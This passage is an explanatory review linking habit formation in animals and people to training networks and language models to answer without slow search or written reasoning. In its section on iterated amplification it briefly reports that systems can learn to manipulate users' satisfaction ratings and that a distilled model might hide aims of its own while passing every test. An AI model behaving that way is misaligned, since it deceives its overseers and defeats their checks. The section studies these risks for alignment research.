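L(π₀) is the length of the description of the defaults, which correspond to habits. L(π | π₀) is the extra length needed to describe how the actual behavior departs from those defaults. The weight λ sets how much brevity matters compared with reward.

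Moskovitz and colleagues simulated this with two neural networks that had the same design and inputs. They added noise to the connections of one, the default network, and rewarded high noise, which limited how much detail those connections could hold. The agent had to find its way to whichever of two places was requested, and one was requested more often. The default network learned to ignore the request, so when the researchers disabled the other network, the agent always went to the place requested more often.

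The theory also explains why long practice makes behavior harder to change. Suppose pressing a lever no longer earns food, and a rat would do best to press only 10% of the time. Departing from its default to press at that rate takes 0.53 bits if the rat has trained briefly and presses half the time by default, but 4.6 bits if long training has raised the default to 98%. In the simulations, agents that had trained for longer took longer to stop pressing, and disabling the default network reduced this effect, much as damage to the DLS does in rats. However, the simulations modeled contingency degradation, so the agents could learn from new experience, unlike a rat in a devaluation test.

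The more flexible network in this theory always makes the final choice, either accepting the default or overriding it. Because both networks run all the time, the theory explains habits as an aid to learning rather than a way to save computation in the moment. It proposes that simple defaults capture what earlier tasks had in common, which helps an animal learn new ones. Simulated agents did learn a new task faster if they had practiced related ones with a penalty on complexity.

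Learning in the default network resembles the repetition account of habit because it depends on the mismatch between the default and what the agent does, rather than directly on reward. But the network learns from the full set of probabilities behind each choice, whereas in the repetition account learning depends only on the action taken. The limit on complexity also makes some habits harder to learn than others.

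### Habits inside a plan

Habits might also make planning itself cheaper. A person planning a meal doesn't consider every possible order of chopping, boiling and frying, but starts from familiar combinations. Éltető and Dayan (2023), in *Habits of Mind*, built a planner that works in this way. It explores possible sequences of actions by simulating where they lead, and chooses which action to explore next by a score:

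score = share of simulations that succeeded + bonus for actions it has rarely tried + h × probability of the action, given the actions before it

The last term is the habit, which the planner learns from sequences it has used before, regardless of the current problem, and h sets its weight. If several actions reliably follow one another, the planner can also treat them as a single step and skip evaluating the stages in between.

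Éltető and Dayan tested the planner on puzzles that required filling an outline with four blocks. In many of the outlines, two or three blocks always appeared together in the same arrangement. After 19 puzzles, the researchers cut the number of possibilities the planner could examine from 50 to as few as one. The planner then did better than one without habits on outlines with the familiar arrangement, but not on the others. When the blocks could be placed in several orders, it favored the familiar order and found a solution after examining fewer possibilities.

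The researchers chose the settings for demonstration rather than fitting them to people's behavior. They set h to 5, and the share of successful simulations cannot exceed 1, so a strong habit could outweigh any difference in how well two actions had done. They had not yet tested whether people plan this way. If people do, a devaluation test could miss the habit, because someone might quickly reject a plan with an unpleasant outcome but still consider only familiar alternatives.

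### What would tell the theories apart

Keramati and colleagues identify situations where their theory makes different predictions from Daw and colleagues'. They also include Anthony Dickinson's account, in which an animal stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a link between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. The table shows what each account predicts after long training.

| What the animal can do | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
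|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions for different rewards of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions for the same reward | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two actions for rewards of clearly different value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

The accounts agree on the two situations that researchers had tested by 2011. The last row describes the clearest test between Keramati and colleagues' rule and Daw and colleagues' rule. If one lever brings a much better reward than the other, a rat does not need exact values to pick the right one. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, which weighs the benefit of thinking against the time it takes, the rat should therefore stop thinking. Daw and colleagues' rule does not depend on the gap between the options, so under it the rat should stay goal-directed.

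Researchers also disagree about whether planning continues once a habit has formed. Daw and colleagues expect activity in planning regions to keep reflecting what the planner would choose, even when stored values control behavior, whereas Keramati and colleagues expect planning to stop. In recordings, Vandaele and colleagues found that the DMS was still active after extended training, while Setogawa and colleagues found that its activity eventually fell. But a region can be active without planning, so researchers would need to check whether its activity predicts what the animal would choose if it did plan.

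Researchers also disagree about why some rats respond to a single bout of illness only after tasting the food again. Keramati and colleagues accept the usual explanation, that the rats need to learn that the food is now unpleasant. Daw and colleagues suggest that the taste makes the planner's estimates more certain, so that planning takes over from the stored values. If they are right, rats with no working stored-value system should not need the second taste.

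Keramati and colleagues propose a maze experiment that bears on the same question. A rat first learns to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. The experimenters then place the rat directly in that arm a few times, with the food missing or appearing at random. This makes the planner less certain but gives the rat no new experience of choosing. The rat then starts from the opposite end of the maze. Keramati and colleagues' theory predicts that it will still head for the same place, while under Daw and colleagues' theory it may switch to making the same turn as before. As in other maze experiments, the researchers would need to check separately that the turn is a habit.

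An experiment could test Moskovitz and colleagues' description-length account by varying how simple a habit is to describe. Suppose two groups of people learn which of two keys to press for each of eight symbols. For one group, round symbols go with the left key and angular ones with the right, while for the other group the pairings are arbitrary. The account predicts that the first group will form habits sooner. The simulated versions of the other two theories store a separate value for each action in each situation, so they give no reason to expect a difference if both groups get the same practice and rewards.

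Hardwick's experiment with time pressure already gives the description-length account some support. Extra practice led people to give the old response only when they were rushed, as expected if a default comes to mind first and a more flexible process then overrides it. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, well-practiced people should not have stopped to think at all, although here too the experimenters had told them about the change.

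## Do people store the results of thinking as well as of acting?

Experiments suggest that people store and reuse conclusions as well as actions. This strengthens the comparison between habits and language models, because a lever press is a movement, whereas a model that stops writing out its reasoning skips some thinking. An answer people have just worked out affects how they answer a related question, and weeks of practice make slow mental steps fast. Researchers disagree about whether practice replaces those steps with a remembered answer or only speeds them up, and there is little evidence that the dorsal striatum is responsible for either.

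### Bribed officers

Gershman and Goodman proposed that a mind should favor storing results it needs often. They also tested whether people reuse results at all. They told 146 people that an enemy was bribing officers in an army. An officer defected with a probability of 0.7 if their superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal, and the general at the top was equally likely to defect or stay loyal. Participants saw whether some officers had defected and guessed whether another had. They also rated their confidence, which the researchers converted into a probability.

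The answer to one question was useful for another. Suppose both of a captain's subordinates have defected. The probability that the captain has defected too is:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

If the army's other captain has also defected, people can use this number to work out that the general has defected with a probability of about 0.80. Someone who wrongly estimated the first captain's probability of defecting at 0.6 and reused that figure would get about 0.73 for the general, so a mistake in the first answer would show up in the second.

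The researchers used each person's answer to the smaller question to calculate an answer to the larger one. When people had seen the smaller question first, this calculated answer weakly predicted the one they gave (a correlation of 0.28). It did not predict their answer when they had seen the larger question first, nor did it predict their answer to a control question of the same form that did not build on an earlier one. In a second experiment, where people had to respond quickly, those who had already answered the smaller question were faster on the larger one, relative to the control question.

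The order effect is a little puzzling, because people could find the captain's probability while working out the general's and reuse it later. Gershman and Goodman suspect that people approach the larger question differently when they already have part of the answer, but they did not test this.

### What else is in the photo?

In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) asked people questions that they could not answer with a formula. Participants imagined that a friend was looking at a photo and had mentioned a table. They estimated the chance that the photo also contained an object whose name begins with C. Listing likely examples in the question, such as a chair or a curtain, raised people's estimates, and listing unlikely ones, such as a cow or a canoe, lowered them, even though every version asked about the same set of objects.

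Everyone then estimated the chance of an object beginning with C or R, without being given examples. People who had just read unlikely examples, such as cows and canoes, still gave lower estimates. Likely examples had no clear effect on the second estimate in this experiment, but they did in a follow-up with 80 people.

In the follow-up, half the second questions shared no letter with the first, so "C" might be followed by "T or R". The correlation between the two answers was 0.15 for these pairs, compared with 0.41 when the questions shared a letter, so people were not simply leaving the slider near its last position. They may have wanted to be consistent, since an object beginning with C or R cannot be less likely than one beginning with C. But reusing the first answer also seemed to save effort. When participants had to remember a string of digits while answering the second question, they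 remembered the digits better if that question shared a letter with the first.

The results with digits also led Dasgupta and colleagues to favor the idea that people store their final estimate rather than the objects they thought of. Remembering digits probably leaves people less able to think of objects. If people reuse the objects, having fewer from the first question should weaken that question's influence on the second. If they reuse only the estimate, the first question's influence should grow, because an estimate based on few objects depends more on the examples in the question. The influence was greatest when people had to remember digits during the first question, as expected if they reuse the estimate.

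### A fast guesser

People in these experiments reused results they had worked out minutes earlier. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that people also learn from many past questions to guess probabilities directly, which is amortization applied to reasoning. In their model, learning adjusts the guesses to minimize their average error. Because the model has limited capacity, its guesses become most accurate for frequent questions and have larger errors for rare ones.

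Suppose a doctor works in a clinic where half the patients tested have a certain disease, and the test is right 90% of the time. After a positive result, the chance of disease is 90%, and the doctor learns to say so without calculating. The doctor then moves to a screening program where only 1% of people have the disease. The chance of disease after a positive result is now about 8%, but the doctor still answers 90% from habit, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for devalued food.

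Psychologists call this mistake base rate neglect, because the doctor ignores how rare the disease is. People also make the opposite mistake, giving new evidence too little weight. The theory attributes both mistakes to what people have learned to rely on. Dasgupta and colleagues produced each mistake in an experiment by changing which questions people answered. Such mistakes are closer to habit than reusing a single answer is, because they depend on a history of similar cases.

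### Counting through the alphabet

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) studied how practice changes a slow mental procedure. People checked equations such as A + 2 = C, which is correct because C comes two letters after A. At first they counted through the alphabet, and each extra letter typically added 400 to 500 milliseconds to their response time. Each person practiced with ten letters and the numbers 2 to 5 over 12 sessions, seeing each equation 72 times.

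By the twelfth session, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2. The experimenters then switched to letters from the other half of the alphabet. People slowed down, and each extra letter again added about 400 milliseconds. Logan concluded that they had learned the answers to particular problems rather than a better way to count.

In Logan's theory, every encounter with a problem leaves a separate memory. When the problem comes up again, the person starts retrieving all these memories while also working through the original procedure, and gives whichever answer comes first. With more memories, at least one is more likely to come back quickly. If a single memory takes anywhere from one to two seconds to retrieve, with all times equally likely, the average is 1.5 seconds. The fastest of nine such memories takes 1.1 seconds on average. Practice can therefore make people faster even if neither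 the original procedure nor the retrieval of any single memory speeds up.

The theory predicts a particular learning curve:

response time = a + bN⁻ᶜ

N is the number of times a person has practiced the problem, a is the shortest time they can reach, b is how much time practice can save, and c sets how quickly they improve. The variation in response times should shrink with the same exponent, c. Both predictions held reasonably well when people added 2, 3 or 4. But when they added 5, response times fell more steeply after about 24 presentations. Several participants said they had deliberately memorized these problems because they were the hardest. Logan also tried the task, and remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders.

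In the repetition account of habit, each press adds to a single tendency, H, rather than leaving a separate memory. To look for separate memories, Logan had some people alternate between judging whether a string of letters was a word and judging whether they could pronounce it. Those who started with the word judgment sped up less than people who judged only whether strings were words, but they were just as good at estimating how often they had seen each string. If the two judgments had pushed a single strength in opposite directions, people should have lost track of how often they had seen each string. Logan accepts that memory could hold both a strength and separate traces.

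Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agrees that practice leads to retrieval but disputes that retrieval races against calculation. Participants learned an invented operation, #, in which 4 # 17 means subtracting 4 from 17, adding 1, and adding the result to 17, which gives 31. By about the sixtieth time they saw a problem, they remembered the answer instead of calculating it. Logan's curve fitted the calculated trials and the retrieved trials separately, but not all the trials together. Rickard argues that people choose one method at the start of each problem because they cannot complete two acts of retrieval at once. Daw and colleagues disagree with Keramati and colleagues in much the same way about whether planning continues once a habit has formed.

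### Remembering, or counting faster?

In *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues challenge the idea that people stop counting. They trained 19 people for 25 sessions, about twice as long as in the original experiment. From the sixth session on, people were faster at adding 5 than at adding 4, so a flat line fitted to the solution times for all the numbers could hide that they were still counting for the smaller ones. The researchers therefore analyzed 2, 3 and 4 apart from the rest.

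| Session | Extra time per letter, adding 2 to 5 | Extra time per letter, adding 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 472 ms | 536 ms |
| 12 | 163 ms | 286 ms |
| 25 | 108 ms | 217 ms |

After 25 sessions, each extra letter still added 217 milliseconds, which is plenty of time to recite it silently. Six of the 19 people never became faster at adding 5 than at adding 4, so they may never have memorized the hardest problems. When another group trained on numbers up to 6, response times dropped at 6 instead of 5. This suggests people memorize the problems that take longest to count.

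These averages could have fallen without anyone counting faster, if people counted on some trials and remembered the answer on others. A person who counted at the original 536 milliseconds per letter on 40% of trials and remembered the answer on the rest would average about 214 milliseconds per letter. Thevenot and colleagues accept that many people may have used a mixture of the two.

Faster counting could also explain Logan's main evidence for memorized answers, which is that people slow down again when given new letters. Someone who has practiced counting from A to J may get faster at moving between those letters without getting any faster from K to T. A better test uses only the practiced part of the alphabet. If people solve B + 3 by counting from B, they pass through the answer to B + 2, so practicing B + 3 should help them with B + 2. Experimenters have found this kind of benefit in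 a version of the task that relied on counting.

However, practice is not always necessary. In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* (Logan and Klapp, 1991), people who memorized six problems by rote became as automatic in one session as others had after 12 sessions with 40 problems. In Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), people who practiced only a few problems were then also quick at solving them in reverse. Someone who knows that D + 3 is G can use that fact to work backward from G, but getting faster at counting forward would not help much.

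*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) combines the two explanations. The model uses either counting or memory, whichever it predicts will be faster, much as Keramati and colleagues' simulated animals take into account the time that planning takes. Practice strengthens the model's memory of answers and speeds up its steps from one letter to the next. The model memorizes larger problems first, as people do. It also reproduces the finding that people trained on letters such as A, C and E relied more on memory than people trained on neighboring letters, such as A, B and C. At the end of training, the model still uses both methods, depending on the problem.

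### Three plus two

The same dispute exists over ordinary addition. Thevenot and colleagues cite a 1972 finding that six-year-olds take about 400 milliseconds longer each time the smaller number increases by one, while adults take only about 20 milliseconds longer. The 1972 researchers thought 20 milliseconds was too short for counting. They proposed that adults normally remember the answer but have to count for 5% of problems, which would produce an average of 20 milliseconds per unit.

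Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* that adults still count when adding two numbers between 1 and 4, but quickly and without noticing. When adults add 1 to another number, their response time rises by about 28 milliseconds for each unit of that number up to 4, and changes irregularly above that. They suggest that rapid counting works only when each quantity fits within a single focus of attention, which holds about four items.

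Their opponents, Chen and Campbell, think people remember the answers and take longer when similar sums interfere. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that interference should also slow people down on somewhat larger sums, where response times are flat. People also add faster if a plus sign appears 150 milliseconds before the numbers, but showing a multiplication sign early does not help them multiply. This suggests that people add by using a procedure, because the plus sign may prepare them to start counting.

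The test that supported counting with letters gives the opposite result with numbers. In three experiments with 108 people, practicing 4 + 3 made them faster at 4 + 3 but not at 4 + 2. This is hard to explain if they solved 4 + 3 by counting through 4 + 2. The result is evidence against a single fast procedure for all simple sums, though it does not rule out counting for still smaller numbers.

Research with children is also divided. Thevenot, Barrouillet and colleagues (2016), in *Ten-year-old children strategies in mental addition*, argue that ten-year-olds' response times fit faster counting better than a switch to remembering the answers. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and Prado (2023) found signs that children start remembering answers to the largest problems before answers to smaller ones, as adults seem to do with letters. In their account, children count and try to remember at the same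 time, and counting can still finish first. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, still describe the debate as heated.

### What people can say about it

Asking people how they reached an answer works best before they have had much practice. In the 1980s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report a thought only if they have attended to it and held it in short-term memory. A beginner working out A + 4 thinks of B, C, D and E in turn and can list them afterward. After practice, each letter may lead to the next without the person attending to it, or the answer may come directly to mind. Either way, they can report only the problem and the answer.

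People's reports cannot settle whether they remember the answers to additions or count automatically. In *Give or Take*, a 2025 study, participants said they had remembered the answer to about 63% of additions and counted for about 24%. But *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, a 2023 brain-imaging study, points out that such reports do not distinguish retrieval from automatic counting, since someone who counts without noticing may sincerely say that they just knew the answer.

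Skilled movement shows a similar loss. In 2001, the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked golfers to describe how to putt in general, and then to recall a putt they had just made. Experienced golfers gave fuller general instructions than beginners but remembered less about the particular putt. They remembered more when they had to use an oddly shaped putter, presumably because they again had to attend to what they were doing. But experts lose access to some of their own steps rather than memory for the task. Chess masters, for example, remember positions from real games far better than beginners do.

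### Is the dorsal striatum involved?

The evidence linking practiced thinking to the dorsal striatum is thin, and most brain research on arithmetic concerns the cortex. As adults practice calculations, activity usually decreases in the frontal and parietal regions that support deliberate calculation. Many researchers report that it also increases in the left temporo-parietal cortex, an area they associate with memory retrieval. With practice, people seem to shift from working answers out to remembering them.

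The 2023 imaging study found a different pattern for very small additions. With age, a region within the parietal cortex, the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, all responded more strongly to changes in the size of the problem. The researchers take this as a sign of automatic counting, and argue that earlier training studies missed it because they used harder problems or isolated facts. The striatum may therefore be involved, but growing up brings other changes besides practice. *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving* (2020) also links the parietal cortex to children's later gains in arithmetic fluency. The hippocampus may also contribute, since Thevenot and Barrouillet cite research suggesting that its spatial mechanisms help children learn to process arithmetic symbols.

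Better evidence that the striatum is involved comes from board games. In 2011, Wan and colleagues scanned professional and amateur players of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. When players had to find the best next move quickly, the caudate became active in professionals but not in amateurs. The group then trained beginners on a simpler game for 15 weeks. Activity in the front of the caudate grew as they learned to find good moves quickly, while activity in the cortex did not change further. People with more caudate activity played better.

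Scans of this kind cannot show that players need the caudate to find a move, and choosing a move is partly choosing an action. The location also complicates a comparison with habit, because on the standard account activity should grow in the rear of the putamen, not in the caudate.

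## How is slow reasoning trained into a network that answers at once?

Engineers let a model reach answers slowly, by searching ahead or writing out steps, and then train a network to give the same answers at once. The network tends to keep most of the benefit when the slow process mainly compares options, but usually loses much of that benefit when every problem needs its own chain of calculations. Even so, small models have learned to multiply very long numbers this way. The approach comes from board games, where a program can either search through the possible moves or pick one almost immediately, as Wan's shogi professionals do.

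### Learning Hex from a slow search

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their two opposite edges. A program can choose a move by tree search, which explores the positions that could follow. A common version simulates thousands of games, tries moves more often if they have gone well so far, and picks the move it has explored most.

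Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, paired this search with a neural network that rates every move in one pass. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. Their method, expert iteration, is a loop:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it prefers.
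3. The apprentice trains on those records until it can predict them from the position alone.
4. The expert uses the improved apprentice to guide its search, and the loop starts again.

In the last step, the search scores each move by adding up three terms:

score = average result so far + bonus for moves rarely tried + 100 × p / (n + 1)

Here p is the probability the apprentice gives the move, and n is the number of simulations that have tried it. A move with a probability of 0.3 starts with a bonus of 30 points, but after 2,999 simulations of that move the bonus is only 0.01. The apprentice's probabilities therefore guide the search at first, and the results of the simulated games can outweigh them later. Éltető and Dayan's planner uses its habits in a similar way.

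Before running the whole loop, Anthony and colleagues tested how well a network could copy an ordinary search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. They trained one network only on the move the search chose, and another on the share of simulations each move received. If the search ran 5,100 simulations on one move and 4,900 on another, the first network would learn that the less-simulated move was wrong, while the second would learn that the two were almost equally good. Both networks failed to predict the search's choice about 47% of the time, but the one trained on shares played better, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other.

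After further training, this network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. One pass through the network was now about as good as a search with 10,000 simulations. A search guided by the network beat the ordinary search in 97% of games. Guidance doubled the search time, but that explains little of the improvement, because an ordinary search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

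### AlphaGo Zero

Also in 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used a similar loop to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying any human games. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A search guided by the network then runs 1,600 simulations and produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, z records the winner as 1 or −1. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce:

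loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicted the winner correctly, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those of the search. The last term discourages large weights. Only z comes from outside the program, and the rules of Go are enough to determine it.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won all 100 games against the earlier version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

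Silver and colleagues also trained a larger version for 40 days and tested how well its network played without search, always taking the move to which it gave the highest probability. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the network alone scored 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the program scored 5,185. Training had still stored a lot of skill in the network, which without search was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144).

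The network in Hex caught up with the search it copied because that search stayed the same. In AlphaGo Zero, each improvement in the network also improved the search, so the search always stayed ahead of the network. The network's fast judgments never removed the need for search, whereas a rat that has formed a habit may press the lever without planning at all.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making*, went further and removed the planner after training, in a method they modeled explicitly on habit formation in the brain. They started with programs that control simulated robots by planning a series of future states, which can take more than a tenth of a second per decision even on a good graphics processor. They trained two small networks to describe each decision. One received only the current situation, and the other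 also received the action the planner had chosen. The training loss was:

loss = error in reproducing the planner's action + β × difference between the two descriptions

The weight β sets how closely the two descriptions must agree. As they converge, the network given only the situation learns to produce the actions the planner would have chosen. In use, this network generates several actions, and another network, the critic, picks the one with the highest expected reward. The system made more than 800 decisions a second on a laptop and performed about as well as the planner, sometimes better.

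The critic checks each action, so the system does more than repeat a response. But the critic learned its values during training, much as a habitual rat, on the stored-value account, learned the value of pressing. If the task stopped rewarding an action, the critic would still rate it highly.

### Amplification with a person in charge

An economic policy or a research plan is harder to score than a game of Go, which has a winner. Developers often train systems on something they can measure instead, such as users' satisfaction ratings, which a system can learn to manipulate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed using the loop from games to address this problem, with the aim of alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want. The proposal is usually called iterated distillation and amplification.

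It replaces the tree search with a person who can consult copies of the model. Suppose the person is asked for the largest risks in a hundred-page design. The person splits the question into smaller ones, perhaps one about each part of the design, gives each to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. This is the amplification step, because the person and the copies together can answer questions that neither could answer alone. In the distillation step, the model is trained to go straight from the original question to the combined answer. The improved model then helps the person with harder questions.

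At first the model gives random answers, so it can learn to answer only the questions the person can answer without its help. Once it can answer those, the person can use it to answer the parts of slightly larger questions. If all goes well, the model eventually gives the answers that an enormous team of copies of the person would have reached. Nobody has to write down what counts as a good answer, because the model learns this from how the person splits questions and combines answers.

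Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five toy problems. In one, the model was given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to say where an item ends up after as many as 64 moves. A 64-move question can be split by asking where the item is after 32 moves and then where 32 more would take it. The model learned the five problems almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

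However, a hand-written program did the splitting instead of a person. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

The main objection is that distillation can produce a model that matches every training answer but behaves differently on other questions. During amplification, a person can follow each smaller question and its answer, but the model then trains only on the original question and the final answer. Christiano and colleagues expect it to learn a different procedure from the person's, which they see as an advantage because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But in the worst case, the model might have developed aims of its own that happened to produce the right answers during training. Its copies would then help to train the next version, which could inherit the flaw.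 A comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), a post that connects the proposal to the Go program, describes making distillation safe as the hardest challenge for the approach.

Supporters reply that the person and the copies together are always somewhat more capable than the single model they are training, so they should be able to check it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with such checks as the model changes. Critics doubt this is enough, because even the first useful model might need a learning process powerful enough to produce hidden aims. The checks would also have to examine more than the model's answers, since a flawed model could answer every test question correctly.

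### Erasing the steps from 12 × 34

In a language model, writing a chain of thought can serve as the slow search. In 2024, researchers tried two quite different ways of training models to give the result of that reasoning directly. The models they used are small or outdated by today's standards.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the written steps a little at a time, a method they call stepwise internalization. Let x be the question, y the answer, and z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the chain of thought. The model first learns to write everything, by minimizing:

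−log P(y, z₁, …, zₘ | x)

This number is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct steps and answer. The researchers then delete the first s tokens of the chain and continue training on what is left:

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x)

The number of deleted tokens grows on a fixed schedule:

s = ⌊Δ × t / T⌋

t is the number of training updates so far, T is the number of updates in one pass through the data, and Δ is the number of tokens that are removed per pass. The brackets mean rounding down. Once s reaches m, no steps are left.

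For 12 × 34, the chain consists of the partial products 48 and 360. Deng and colleagues wrote every number backward, which makes the steps easier to predict. So 48 becomes 8 4, 360 becomes 0 6 3, and the answer, 408, becomes 8 0 4.

| Stage | Steps the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
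| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the model can no longer write the 8 from the first partial product but still has to write what follows, so it must account for the missing digit without writing it. By stage 6, it must do this for the whole calculation.

The experiments used longer numbers and 808,000 training problems of each length. With eight tokens removed per pass, the model had about 3,200 updates to adapt to each deletion. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers took about 246 tokens of written steps, so removing them all required about 31 passes.

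Training was fragile because each deletion suddenly changed what the model had to do. The program that adjusts the weights uses running estimates from recent updates to set the size of the next ones. A deletion makes those estimates misleading, so Deng and colleagues reset them each time. They also deleted at least one extra token about 2% of the time, to give the model early practice with the next stage. In a test with seven-digit numbers, accuracy briefly fell to zero partway through training and then recovered. It did not fully recover when the researchers left out either precaution, or when they removed 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. Even with both precautions, one run on nine-digit numbers solved the problems while another failed, though the two differed only in their random starting point.

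Removing steps from the end of the chain worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. The researchers suspect that the model can spread the work of early steps over the whole question, but has only a few positions in which to do the work of late steps, because those depend on earlier ones.

When training succeeded, GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing any steps, and it was about 11 times as fast as when it wrote them. When trained only on questions and answers, the same model got 29% of four-digit problems right and none of the nine-digit ones. Training on written steps therefore helped the model learn to multiply without them.

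The model must have learned some general way to multiply, though its accuracy alone does not show how it does so. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, and the model trained on fewer than a million of them, so it cannot have memorized the products one by one, as people seem to have done with the answers to Logan's alphabet problems. With 11-digit numbers, it could not learn to answer with all the steps removed, but with some of them removed it was still right more than 70% of the time at four times the usual speed.

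Results were weaker on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | Trained on answers only | Stepwise internalization | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Mistral 7B, with about seven billion parameters, recovered a little under half of the difference between training on answers alone and writing the steps. Phi-3 recovered almost none of it. Training removed eight tokens of the written steps per pass for these two larger models, but only one for the GPT-2 models, so some of the shortfall may come from the faster schedule rather than the models themselves.

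Word problems were probably harder because each one requires the model to work out which calculations to do, while long multiplication always follows the same procedure. Length does not explain the difference, because the written steps for word problems were only about 20 tokens long.

### Keep the answer, discard the reasoning

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed the reasoning all at once. Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. The same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, served as both teacher and student.

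One of their tasks was to join the last letters of two words, so "Edgar Bob" becomes "rb". The slow method, called Rephrase and Respond, has the model restate the question in more detail before answering. The researchers ran it eight times on each question. If six runs gave "rb" and two gave "br", they kept "rb", and if no answer won a majority, they dropped the question. They then trained the model to give the kept answer directly from the original question, without the restatement, so they never needed to know the correct answer.

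They applied the same idea to other slow methods and tasks, with different ways of checking that the answers were consistent.

| Task | Direct answers before training | Slow method | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia questions containing a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
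| Judging which of two replies is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The letter task shows the largest gain, but it is not the best evidence that the model internalized reasoning. The student rose from 30% to 98% while its teacher scored only 44.5%, so it probably did more than copy the teacher. Choosing the majority answer removed many of the teacher's mistakes, and training without that filter gave 87.5%. Training the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, gave 69.5% without using the slow method. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from showing the model consistent examples of what the task required.

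The judging task is more convincing. The slow method had the model list criteria, score both replies on each one and combine the scores, which took about 2,100 tokens per comparison. After training, the model needed four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the slow method had. It also did better than the slow method on conversations from a different source than its training data. Filtering probably helped here too, because the researchers kept only the comparisons in which the same reply won in either order.

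The method failed on grade-school mathematics. The model solved about 53% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. After training to answer directly, it solved 7%, no better than before the training. Yu and colleagues compare this to people, who also cannot do some tasks without deliberate thought.

Limited training data may explain part of the failure. Yu and colleagues' model trained on only 7,461 word problems, and about 43% of the answers it learned from were wrong. Deng and colleagues' Mistral model reached 38% after training on 378,000 examples with answers alone. Because the models also differed, the comparison cannot show how much the extra data helped. It does suggest that a model can solve more of these problems directly than Yu and colleagues' 7% implies, even if it never trains on the steps.

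### From the end of the reasoning to the first token

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results with a newer model on questions that list the possible answers. Like Yu and colleagues' method, its Reasoning-to-Readout Self-Distillation uses one model as both teacher and student and doesn't need correct answers. It trains on the probability the model assigns to each option instead of on a single final answer.

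They begin by reading a decision from the model before it writes anything. The prompt gives the question, labels the options A, B and so on, and ends just where the label of the answer should come. Duan and colleagues take the model's probabilities for the next token, keep only those of the valid labels, and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

p(option) = exp(score of its label) / sum of exp(score) over all valid labels

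The scores are the numbers the model computes for each token before it turns them into probabilities. Computing them takes one forward pass, and the researchers call this a readout.

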